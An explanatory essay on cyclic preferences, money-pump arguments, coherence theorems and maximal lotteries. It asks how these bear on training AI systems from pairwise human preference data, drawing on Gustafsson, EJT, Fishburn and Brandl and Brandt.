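Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that the weak standard tests the wrong thing, because a person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but change it from time to time. Someone who switched between the three rankings in the A/B/C population, using each as often as it occurs there, would produce the same percentages without ever having a cyclic preference. After reviewing Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, they concluded that there was still no clear evidence of individuals with intransitive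 preferences.

But their mixture standard is easy to pass. A person can answer in the cycle A, B, C half the time and in the reverse cycle the other half. They then choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, which meets the standard even though they never give a consistent set of answers. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has similarly objected that percentages alone aren't enough, and that researchers need to look at which answers a person gives together.

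Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Tversky's gambles and two newer sets. They used 60,000 choices to calculate 600 measures of the evidence for or against transitivity, and only 11 showed substantial evidence against it. All 11 came from versions Meta had tuned for chat or instructions. A model that chooses at random can pass the mixture standard, so passing doesn't prove that a model has stable preferences.

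A single score can't match long-run choices that form a cycle, whatever causes the cycle. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the person's criterion shifts between occasions, the AI can ask which one matters now, but asking won't work if the person has a stable cyclic preference.

### What data would settle the matter?

Researchers would need each person to compare all three pairs in each set of three responses several times, in both orders and on different days, with other questions in between so that they can't answer from memory. The pattern of answers would then point to the source of a cycle.

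| Pattern | Likely source |
|---|---|
| People contradict their own earlier answers, and the pooled cycle fades as judgments accumulate | Random error |
| Each person keeps one consistent ranking, but the pooled cycle remains | Disagreement between people |
| A person's answers are consistent on each day but follow a different ranking on another day | Shifting criteria |
| A person gives the same cycle again and again | A cyclic preference or a stable mistake |

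The sample must be large enough to measure the cyclic part. If five different people judge each pair, the standard error of the cyclic part can be as large as 26 points, so the 33.3 points in the A/B/C example could easily be due to chance. With 100 people per pair, the standard error is at most about 6 points.

Most statistical tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small study will usually find no cycle, whether or not one exists. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) instead develops a test to confirm that the weak standard holds. A developer who wants to justify using a single reward would need this kind of evidence.

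The study would be affordable for a large AI company. Suppose it used 200 random prompts with three responses each, and had 100 people each judge every pair four times. That is 240,000 labels, which would cost $24,000 to $168,000 at the prices the Skywork team paid. If 6% of the sets contained a cycle, the study would find about 12 and estimate the rate to within roughly three percentage points. The prompts should come from real use. If researchers instead handpicked responses that were each best in a different way, they would find more cycles than users encounter. Researchers should also ask people to explain any cycle they repeat, because people can repeat a mistake as consistently as a preference.

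## Do money pumps show that an AI must maximize utility?

Even if such a study found cycles that people repeat and stand by, a developer who built an AI to follow them would still face an old warning that anyone who acts on cyclic preferences will pay for things they already have. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* traces the warning to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, which introduced the academic with three job offers. In Gustafsson's version, the dean charges $20 for each change of contract. The academic pays to move from full professor to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full, so he ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

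### The pump, step by step

Suppose an AI agent chooses among A, B and C for the A/B/C population and always follows the majority. It starts with A, and each swap costs one cent from a shared budget.

1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as the majority does.
2. When it prefers one option to another, it will pay a cent to swap.
3. It therefore pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A.
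4. It now has A again and is three cents poorer.
5. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing every trade.
6. A rational agent would not pay for what it could have kept for nothing, so the agent's preferences are irrational.

The trader can then start again from the top.

The argument works only if the agent's preferences stay the same throughout and concern only which option it ends up with. If it also cared about the route, going around the cycle might be worth three cents to it. The agent must also want each swap enough to pay something for it. This assumption seems safe here, since the majorities are 60%, 75% and 65% and a cent would change few minds. Finally, the agent must judge each trade in isolation, without remembering what it gave up or looking ahead.

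Foresight is enough to stop this pump. An agent that knows about all three trades can work backwards from the last, where it would give up B for A. Accepting the second trade therefore means ending up with A, three cents poorer. The agent would rather keep C, one cent poorer, so it would refuse the second trade. The first trade is then a choice between A and C, so the agent makes an ordinary purchase, paying one cent for the option it prefers, and stops trading.

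### A pump for agents that look ahead

Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump isn't very convincing, since losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that you're irrational. In his stronger version, the agent again starts with A, but it knows the whole schedule of offers in advance.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | It pays one cent, keeps A, and trading ends | It gets the second offer |
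| Second | It swaps A for B, and trading ends | It gets the third offer |
| Third | It swaps A for C | It keeps A for nothing |

The agent would take C at the third offer because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, so it would take B instead, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B. The agent prefers A to B, even at the cost of a cent, so it accepts the first offer. This time, looking ahead led the agent to pay to keep A, when it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

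Some philosophers distrust this reasoning because it can require an agent to trust its own later rationality after it has already made a mistake. Gustafsson's schedule avoids the problem by putting the recommended choice first and ending the trading there. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse the first two offers. It would then take C at the third, which would make refusing B a mistake and contradict the supposition. So refusing the second offer is irrational, and the same reasoning then rules out refusing the first. A longer schedule makes the agent pay more than $1,000,000 to keep A, provided that an extra cent never changes which option it prefers.

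One can still reject some of the premises. Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, and not on what the agent planned or turned down earlier. He also assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. His argument therefore doesn't require that anyone will ever meet such a trader, or that consistent preferences are useful, so a developer can't use it to predict what an AI will lose in practice.

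Ruling out cycles is also far from enough to make an agent maximize expected utility, which requires completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no view about how A compares with C, has no cycle, yet its preferences are neither complete nor transitive. Gustafsson also argues for each axiom, but his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes the other three and is, by his own account, only almost a money pump. If completeness fails, the rest of the case for utility maximization fails too.

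### The reply that there are no coherence theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) mainly targets completeness. The post attacks an argument that was popular in AI safety for about fifteen years. Its proponents claimed that theorems show that any agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They expected sufficiently advanced AI systems to avoid such strategies, and therefore to behave as if they maximized expected utility.

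EJT replies that no such theorem exists. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They do appear in the complete class theorem, but that theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating these assumptions can lead an agent to pursue dominated strategies, but they rest on premises that a critic can deny.

Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, their preferences are incomplete, and they have what philosophers call a preferential gap between the two. A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. But the person's preferences don't require them to accept, and they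 can protect themselves by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. EJT proves that an agent following this rule never has to act against its preferences, provided that it knows the trades in advance, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. *Absolutist AI* (2023) likewise notes that agents with incomplete preferences may follow dominated strategies but don't have to.

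None of this justifies cyclic preferences. The majority preference in the A/B/C example is complete, but it violates the transitivity that EJT's proof assumes. When a commenter offered the penny-a-swap pump as a counterexample to the post, EJT answered that it "establishes only acyclicity". Utility maximization requires more than acyclicity, but the A/B/C majority preference lacks even that. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't use completeness, so rejecting completeness doesn't undermine it.

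EJT's rule would still protect the majority-following agent from Gustafsson's schedule, but it would make the agent act against one of its preferences. Suppose the agent refuses to pay a cent for A. The rule then forbids B, which the agent likes less than A minus a cent, and after that it forbids C, which the agent likes less than B. So the agent keeps A for nothing, even though at the last step it prefers C to A. One commenter said more generally that an agent with cyclic preferences can always escape a money pump by refusing any trade that would complete it, but that this policy may have its own drawbacks.

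### Objections in the discussion

Many readers disliked the post's title. They count von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as a coherence theorem because it connects principles of choice with a property of agents. One of them also doubted that anybody held the view the post attacked, since a powerful AI could break the axioms on some trivial matter that never comes up. EJT replied that the post targeted the weaker claim that every agent that isn't a maximizer will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The dispute over the word "theorem" doesn't affect that claim.

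A more serious objection was that an agent following EJT's rule would eventually behave as if it had a complete ranking. Each time the agent turns something down, it narrows what it may choose later, so after enough choices an observer would see what looks like a complete ranking. EJT accepted that this could happen, but said that it might take a very long time or never happen.

EJT also argued that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is losing anything. If an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla, it is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. Allowing preferences over sequences makes cycles easier to excuse, but it also makes "maximizing utility" a nearly empty description. Tan and colleagues point out that even an agent that does nothing maximizes some utility function.

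Another reader found a case where following the rule leads to a bad choice. An agent turns down X in favour of a gamble, and the gamble goes badly. Someone then offers a slightly worse version of X, which is still better than what the agent now has, but the rule forbids the trade. EJT agreed, and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

EJT had assumed that agents know in advance which trades they will face, but late in the discussion came to doubt that this is a reasonable assumption for predicting what advanced AI systems will do. This was the most important concession, because without that assumption the simple money pumps that foresight blocks become relevant again. EJT allowed that in that case there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

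### Can a trader pump the maximal lottery?

Suppose the agent starts with the minimax policy's lottery over A, B and C instead of with one of the three. Nothing beats that lottery, so an agent that follows majorities never pays to leave it, and the simple pump can't begin.

However, the trader can still take the agent's money by using ties. A reader of EJT's post described a pump that exploits indifference, and a version of it works here if any sum of money, however small, breaks a tie. The lottery ties with A, so the agent will swap the lottery for A if the trader adds one cent. The agent then pays three cents to swap A for C. The lottery also ties with C, so the agent will swap C for the lottery if the trader adds another cent. The agent ends up with the lottery again and has lost one cent.

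An agent that looks ahead avoids that version, but the trader can rearrange the same trades into Gustafsson's schedule. The first offer is to keep the lottery for one cent, the second is C for two cents, and the third is A with a one-cent bonus. If the agent reached the third offer, it would take A and the bonus rather than keep the lottery for free. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between C for two cents and A with the bonus, and it prefers C. So at the first offer it is choosing between the lottery for one cent and C for two cents, and it prefers the lottery. It accepts the first offer and pays one cent for a lottery it already had.

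An unbeaten lottery therefore does not protect an agent that judges trades by majority preference. A deployed minimax policy avoids these pumps simply because it draws one response, gives it, and makes no trades.

### After the draw

The lottery is unbeaten only until someone sees the result.

| Response drawn | Chance | Best replacement | Share who prefer the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | C | 60% |
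| B | 20% | A | 65% |
| C | 30% | B | 75% |

Whichever response the lottery draws, a majority of people would prefer to swap it for the replacement, 65.5% on average. But an agent that always swapped would give A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. People comparing that policy with the original lottery would split evenly, because the original ties with everything, so always swapping is no improvement overall.

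A trader can profit from this too. Before the draw, the trader offers to leave if the agent pays one cent. If the agent refuses, the trader waits for the result and offers the popular replacement for two cents. The agent knows that it would accept, and that it would then have paid two cents for a policy that only ties with the lottery. So it pays the one cent now, although it could have had the lottery for free by refusing both offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump of this form, in which A, B and C each have a one-third chance. Gustafsson's defence of the independence axiom also relies on an offer made after a chance event.

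To keep the lottery without paying, an agent that draws B must give B even though it prefers A. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan even when one's later preferences favour abandoning it. EJT's rule can't make the agent do this, because in its corrected form it no longer applies once the draw has resolved the uncertainty.

### Is it rational to stick to the draw?

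Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is no defence of cyclic preferences, however the agent carries it out. If the agent gives B while preferring A, it acts against its own judgment, because its preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. Its original reason for the plan, that no other policy beat the lottery, also no longer applies, because the agent is now choosing between B and A.

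The agent might instead change its preferences to favour B. Gustafsson replies that an agent that must abandon its preferences to avoid losing money has conceded that something was wrong with them. He also doesn't think it is rational to value keeping to a plan for its own sake, which he likens to caring about a sunk cost.

The remaining response is to make oneself unable to deviate from a plan. Gustafsson objects that people who have made a plan can still break it. He adds that the original problem didn't include the option of binding oneself, and that doing so could cost more than it saves.

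The point about ability has less force for software. A developer can write a program that samples one response and stops, without ever comparing B with A. Gustafsson could answer that such a program never faces the pump, so avoiding the loss doesn't show that the preferences behind it are rational. That is correct, but the developer only needs a policy that avoids needless losses in the situations it will meet, not preferences that would be rational in every possible situation.

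An agent can also benefit from committing to a plan. A commenter on EJT's post cites Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if you are going to pay on arrival. Once in town, you would prefer to keep your money, so if you reconsider every plan, you never get the lift. An agent that reconsiders every draw has a similar problem, because it pays for swaps that leave its policy no better.

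The lottery still gives more people an answer they would want to replace. If the policy always gave A, 60% of people would prefer the best replacement. Under the lottery, that share averages 65.5%, mainly because the policy sometimes gives C, which three-quarters of people would exchange for B. So a developer who cares most about how people judge the answer they get has a reason to give A every time. Keeping whichever answer the lottery draws makes sense for a developer who judges whole policies, but it is harder to maintain when users can ask for another answer.

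Models trained on a single reward face a milder form of the same problem, since the KL penalty means they sometimes give a response when they could have given a higher-scoring one. But swapping each response for a higher-scoring one has to stop at the top of the ranking, whereas swapping it for one that a majority prefers can cycle forever.

### Whose preferences does the trader exploit?

Nobody in the A/B/C population would agree to all three swaps. The 40% who rank A first oppose swapping A for C, the 25% who rank C first oppose swapping C for B, and the 35% who rank B first oppose swapping B for A. Each swap goes ahead because the other two groups outvote the one opposed. If everyone shares the cost, the population ends up back at A with less money. A trader can therefore pump a public that decides one swap at a time by majority vote, even if nobody in it is irrational.

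An AI has this weakness if it adopts the majority's preferences as its own. In a footnote, Gustafsson describes such an agent as a "dedicated democrat", who prefers one option to another whenever most people do. A developer could build one by accident. For example, an AI agent editing a document might replace its draft whenever a preference model favours the new version. With drafts like A, B and C, it would go from A to C to B and back to A, using computation each time, even without a trader.

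A minimax policy learns from the same preference model but doesn't use it when generating an answer. Best-of-Nash, which solves the game anew for each prompt, does use a preference model then, but it compares all the candidates together and samples once. So the money pump is a good argument against using pairwise majorities to choose each action, but a much weaker one against learning from cyclic preferences.

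Even for the editing agent, stopping the loop doesn't ensure that it ends with the right draft. If the developer forbids it to return to a draft it has abandoned, it goes from A to C to B and stops, having paid twice for a draft that 65% of people like less than A. An agent that maximized the best-fitting rewards from earlier would be immune to every pump described here, but those rewards rank B first, so it would also end up with B, after paying once.

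An AI might also lose its cyclic preferences without help from a developer. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the system would have to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make it a priority, want to avoid that loss, and be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but possibly so little that it often makes no difference. The training method matters too. *Absolutist AI* points out that coherence arguments assume a training reward that depends only on the value of outcomes, which not every method uses.

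### Do capable models become coherent anyway?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing models have coherent preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Preference cycles among random sets of three outcomes were rarer in more capable models, and fell below 1% in the largest. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In response to open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

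In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave newer models a harder test. They took 100 statements from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, varying the amount of the feature that made it attractive or unattractive. They compared every version with 30 other statements. As a statement becomes more attractive, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition. Larger versions of GPT-5.4 were not reliably more coherent, and letting a model reason before answering improved coherence more than making it bigger.

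| GPT-5.4 version | Sequences passed, reasoning off | Sequences passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These results conflict less than they seem. Three outcomes picked at random from a varied list usually differ a lot in appeal, so errors seldom produce a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues tested small differences, and their test is also stricter than a test for cycles. If a model chooses one version over an alternative 70% of the time, but chooses a more attractive version over the same alternative only 65% of the time, the sequence fails the test even though the model still prefers both versions to the alternative. The failures are good evidence against a tidy utility function, but weaker evidence of cyclic preferences.

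Neither team offered its models a series of trades, so neither measured how much a trader could extract from them. The low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found also don't show that capable systems drop cycles on their own. Developers commonly train language models to maximize a single reward, which could have made the models' choices more consistent.

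## Is the randomized policy coherent in a weaker sense?

A randomized policy trained on a preference model has no single reward to keep its choices consistent, but there are weaker kinds of consistency than maximizing a utility function. Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) describes one that permits cycles. His theory assigns numbers to pairs of gambles instead of to single gambles.

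### Utilities for pairs of gambles

For any two gambles p and q, the theory supplies a number φ(p, q). The agent prefers p if the number is positive, prefers q if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. The function φ must have two properties:

- Swapping the gambles only changes the sign, so φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q).
- The value for a mixture is the average of the values for its parts. For example, a fifty-fifty mixture of p and r has the value ½φ(p, q) + ½φ(r, q) against q. The same holds for mixtures in the second position.

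Mathematicians call such a function skew-symmetric and bilinear, so economists call the theory SSB utility. The averaging property means that the values for sure options determine all the others:

φ(p, q) = the sum, over all options a and b, of p(a) × q(b) × φ(a, b).

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), where u is a gamble's average utility. In that case φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) add up to zero, as reward gaps do, which rules out a cycle. SSB utility doesn't require them to add up to zero, so it allows cycles.

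Majority margins are another case. The A/B/C population gives these values of φ for the row against the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

The values around the cycle add up to 1. A fifty-fifty mixture of A and B has a value of 0.15 against C, the average of −0.20 and 0.50, so people prefer the mixture's response to C 57.5% of the time.

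Fishburn proves that an agent's preferences fit some such φ exactly when they satisfy continuity, convexity and symmetry. Convexity means that if the agent prefers p to both q and r, it also prefers p to every mixture of q and r. Likewise, if it is indifferent between p and each of them, or prefers each of them to p, the same is true of every mixture. Symmetry means that if q lies exactly midway between p and r, swapping p and r leaves certain ties among their mixtures intact.

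| Axiom | Expected utility | SSB utility |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Required | Kept, because having no preference counts as indifference |
| Continuity | Required | Kept |
| Transitivity | Required | Dropped |
| Independence | Required | Weakened to convexity and symmetry |

The majority preference in the example breaks independence as well as transitivity. A beats B by 30 points, but a fifty-fifty mixture of B and C beats a fifty-fifty mixture of A and C, because the value of φ for the A–C mixture against the B–C mixture is (0.30 − 0.20 − 0.50)/4 = −0.10.

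This reversal happens only if the two gambles are drawn separately. If one coin toss decided whether both gambles gave C, they would differ only when the toss didn't give C, and the mixture containing A would win by 15 points. Fishburn finds independence attractive when a shared process settles both gambles, but thinks its appeal is an illusion when they have no causal connection. Two policies that each sample their own response have no such connection, so his case against independence applies to them.

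### Fishburn on cycles and money pumps

Fishburn considers some cyclic preferences reasonable. He cites a 1954 experiment in which Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, all in the same direction, because they always chose the partner who was better on two of the three qualities. Coin tosses would have produced about as many cycles, but in both directions.

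Fishburn also shows that preferences over gambles can form a cycle even when preferences over the sure options don't. Someone who always prefers a bigger pay rise to a smaller one might still prefer a 90% chance of a 6% rise to a 72% chance of an 8% rise, and that to a 61% chance of a 10% rise, but prefer the last gamble to the first. He constructs a φ that fits these preferences, with values of about 0.16, 0.05 and 0.14 around the cycle.

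Fishburn has two objections to the money pump argument. The first is that it adds strategy and deception to a simple choice, and that no sensible person who understood the trades would accept them. This objection has little force against Gustafsson's version, in which the agent knows every offer in advance. The second is that the argument leaves out mixtures. When A, B and C form a cycle, none of them is a satisfactory choice, but some mixture of them is unbeaten, and an agent could choose that.

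*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017; journal version 2020) takes this objection further, arguing that an agent holding its best mixture would not be tempted to exchange it. That is true if the agent refuses trades between things it likes equally. But if one cent is enough to break a tie, a trader can still use the agent as a money pump, as the previous section showed. SSB utility therefore offers a sensible choice from a fixed set of options but does not protect the agent against every series of offers.

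### Consistency when the menu changes

Economists often defend transitivity by arguing that without it, there may be no best option. But Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that if preferences are continuous and convex, every closed menu that contains all mixtures of its members has at least one unbeaten member, even if the preferences are cyclic.

Brandl and Brandt then ask whether choosing unbeaten members is consistent from one menu to another. They use two conditions that go back to the economist Amartya Sen:

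- Contraction: if an agent chooses something from a menu, it also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- Expansion: if an agent chooses something from each of two menus, it also chooses it from the combined menu, including any new mixtures.

They prove that, under mild technical assumptions, an agent's choices meet both conditions exactly when some continuous and convex preference relation, not necessarily transitive, explains them.

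With majority margins, a lottery is unbeaten if no single response beats it. It therefore stays unbeaten when responses outside the lottery are removed from the menu. A lottery that is unbeaten on two menus is also unbeaten on the combined menu, which contains no new responses. So if a developer adds a fourth response that loses to the lottery over A, B and C, the lottery remains a correct choice.

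The Borda score doesn't have this property. B has the highest score among A, B and C, but if C is unavailable, A wins by 65% to 35%. B was on both menus, so contraction fails. A developer can avoid this by calculating the scores once, from all three responses, and using them for every menu. But then B beats A even when they are the only two options, because of how people compare each of them with C. A reward model that is trained once works this way. Refitting it for each menu would make contraction fail again.

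In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Brandt (2019) compares maximal lotteries with five common voting rules, including Borda and instant-runoff voting. All five can select an option from a menu and then reject it from a smaller menu, but maximal lotteries can't.

However, contraction applies only if everything in the lottery is still available. It therefore allows the policy to go from giving A half the time to always giving it when C is withdrawn from the A/B/C example. The two conditions also allow an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A when it sees only two options at a time. Ruling that out would require a stronger condition, and the ones economists use reimpose transitivity.

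### How randomization avoids Arrow's impossibility

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. It allows people to hold any rankings and requires the collective ranking to be transitive. Arrow showed that the only rules meeting two further conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
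- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between two options depends only on how individuals compare those two.

Majority rule meets both conditions but can produce cycles. Borda always produces a ranking but violates the second condition. Suppose the 25% who rank the responses C, A, B change to A, C, B. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, but A's total support rises from 1.05 to 1.30 while B's stays at 1.10, so the group's preference between them reverses.

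Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and let the group choose among lotteries. They require collective preferences over lotteries to be continuous, convex and symmetric, as in SSB utility. Under these requirements, with at least five options, any rule that treats everyone equally and meets versions of Arrow's conditions for lotteries must compare lotteries by majority margins. The lotteries unbeaten under this rule are the maximal lotteries.

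The theorem depends on the strong assumption that each person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the result they like better, no matter how much better it is. Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least four options, a rule can treat everyone equally and meet Arrow's conditions only if people compare lotteries this way. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who apply the theorem to AI alignment, list continuity, convexity and symmetry but refer to the rest only as "other technical assumptions".

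Strength of preference causes trouble because people have to measure it on some scale. Suppose two people rate X, Y and Z from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and the group adds up the ratings. The first person's ratings are 1, 0 and 0, and the second's are 1/3, 1 and 0, so X beats Y by 4/3 to 1. If the first person comes to like Y better than Z and raises Y's rating to 1/2, Y beats X by 3/2 to 4/3. The group's preference between X and Y has reversed, even though neither person's has.

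The assumption rules out most people who maximize expected utility. The exceptions sort the options into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, and care about nothing else. It can even give cyclic preferences to a person with a perfectly consistent ranking of the sure options. The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described this paradox in 1959. Brandl and Brandt illustrate it with three lotteries over four options:

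| Lottery | Best option | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Q | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| R | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

P gives a better result than Q 60% of the time. Q gives a better result than R 40% of the time, a worse one 36% of the time, and the same result the rest of the time. R gives a better result than P 60% of the time. Someone who prefers whichever option is more likely to give the better result therefore has cyclic preferences. The theorem makes collective choice orderly partly by assigning individuals preferences like these, which are less orderly than those of utility maximizers.

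A different theorem avoids this assumption because it uses only people's rankings of the options, not their comparisons of lotteries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) builds on a 2016 result that derives maximal lotteries from two other conditions. Population-consistency means that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they merge. Composition-consistency rules out, among other things, influencing the result by adding near-copies of an option. Given some background conditions, such as treating all options alike, maximal lotteries are the only method that meets both.

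This is a better foundation for a developer who has only pairwise comparisons. It shows that the method handles groups and near-copies consistently, but it doesn't show that any individual would be happy with the lottery the method selects.

### Do people compare gambles this way?

Brandl and Brandt cite experimental support for their assumption. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of three gambles based on the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox and looked for cycles in people's choices. They tested 11 sets on 100 participants and found cases that appeared to violate transitivity.

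Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected that Butler and Pogrebna's statistical tests couldn't properly distinguish cyclic preferences from a mixture of consistent ones. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence, but stressed that he and Pogrebna had taken no position on which way the cycles would run. Comparing gambles by the chance of a better result predicts cycles in only one direction, so a cycle in the other direction would be evidence against both transitivity and Brandl and Brandt's assumption.

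Tversky's gambles from 1969 provide another test. The 7/24 chance of $5.00 pays more than the 8/24 chance of $4.75 about 29% of the time and less about 24% of the time, so someone who goes by the chance of a better result takes the bigger prize. They would do the same for every neighbouring pair. But the 11/24 chance of $4.00 pays more than the 7/24 chance of $5.00 about 32% of the time and less only 29% of the time. The assumption therefore predicts the cycle that Tversky was looking for, yet the 1985 reanalysis described earlier found clear evidence of it in only one student. The reanalysis could have missed a weak tendency, but one clear case is poor support for a rule that everyone is supposed to follow.

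The assumption is least plausible when the stakes are high. Suppose one medical chatbot always gives a good answer, while another gives a slightly better answer 51% of the time and a dangerous one 49% of the time. Someone who goes only by the chance of a better answer would prefer the second chatbot, though most people presumably wouldn't.

Labelers in RLHF don't compare lotteries, so their data can't show whether they would choose this way. But a developer can get consistent choices from changing menus without assuming that they would. Majority margins are skew-symmetric whatever individuals think about gambles, so a policy that is unbeaten by those margins satisfies contraction and expansion. The assumption is needed only to claim that the policy also combines people's own preferences over lotteries in the way Arrow wanted.

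### Independence when an agent acts for several people

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against independence on different grounds. It starts with a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who derived independence from the assumptions that an agent carries out its plans and that, at each step, it considers only what can still happen. An agent that also considers what can no longer happen could therefore violate independence and still carry out its plans. This is resolute choice, which Gustafsson rejects for the reasons given earlier.

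The essay quotes the decision theorist Scott Garrabrant, who thinks utility theory went wrong by accepting the second assumption. He points out that the usual arguments assume an agent stops caring about possibilities once it learns they didn't happen. He thinks an agent acting for several people may have good reason to keep caring about them.

His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Bob may get a job in California, and otherwise they will move to Atlanta or Boston. Garrabrant ranks gambles by the geometric mean of the parties' expected utilities. With two parties who count equally, this gives the same order as multiplying the two utilities together. Suppose they are as follows:

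| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If only Atlanta and Boston are available, the couple prefers Boston. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.28 and Bob's is 0.84, for a product of about 0.24. With Boston as the fallback, they are 0.20 and 0.96, for a product of about 0.19. The couple now prefers Atlanta, which violates independence. Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants, so it seems fair to let Alice have her way if the job falls through. The couple would honour that bargain by still choosing Atlanta after the bad news.

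Defenders of expected utility reply that the couple's choices do fit a utility function if it takes fairness into account. Moving to Atlanta after Bob had a good chance of California is a different outcome from moving there when he never had that chance, so the two can have different utilities. In a comment on the essay, EJT argues similarly about a violation of independence that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. EJT argues that getting nothing is more disappointing when one could have had a certain million, so it isn't the same outcome in both cases.

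The essay objects that this defence makes independence impossible to violate, because one can always describe the outcomes in more detail. Another commenter suggested a test in which the money goes to a charity and the person choosing never learns the result, so disappointment can't affect the choice. EJT knew of no such study.

The defence preserves utility theory, but it doesn't help a developer who wants an ordinary reward model, which scores each response on its own. Under the defence, the value of a response would depend on how likely the policy was to give each of the others, just as a fairness-sensitive utility for Atlanta depends on how likely California was.

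Garrabrant's argument doesn't support maximal lotteries either. His couple would strictly prefer a fair coin toss between Atlanta and Boston to either city for certain, because the toss gives Alice 0.4 and Bob 0.5, for a product of 0.20. A maximal lottery only ties with each option in it, as the lottery over A, B and C does. The couple's preference for the coin toss also violates convexity, so no SSB utility function can represent it.

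The two approaches lead to different policies even when there is no cycle. In a 51–49 split between two responses, the maximal lottery always picks the response the larger group prefers. If each group cares only about getting its own response, Garrabrant's method, with each group weighted by its size, picks the smaller group's response 49% of the time. A developer who wants to randomize to be fair to minorities would need a rule like Garrabrant's and a measure of how much each group values each response. Pairwise choices don't provide that measure.

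## Does the randomized policy serve people better?

Pairwise choices record which response people prefer, but not how much better off it makes them. To compare how well policies serve people, suppose each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and average each policy's utility over the population. The same votes can come from different utilities, so which policy has the higher average can depend on information the votes don't contain.

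In the A/B/C population, suppose everyone's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.5 and their last 0. A averages 0.525, because it is worth 1 to the 40% who rank it first and 0.5 to the 25% who rank it second. Suppose instead that people who rank A first value only A, those who rank B first value B and C equally, and those who rank C first value C and A equally. Each response is worth 1 to the people who value it and 0 to everyone else. If people break ties in the same order as before, every percentage in the original table stays the same.

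| Policy | Second choice worth half | Unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| Always B | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Always C | 0.425 | 0.60 |
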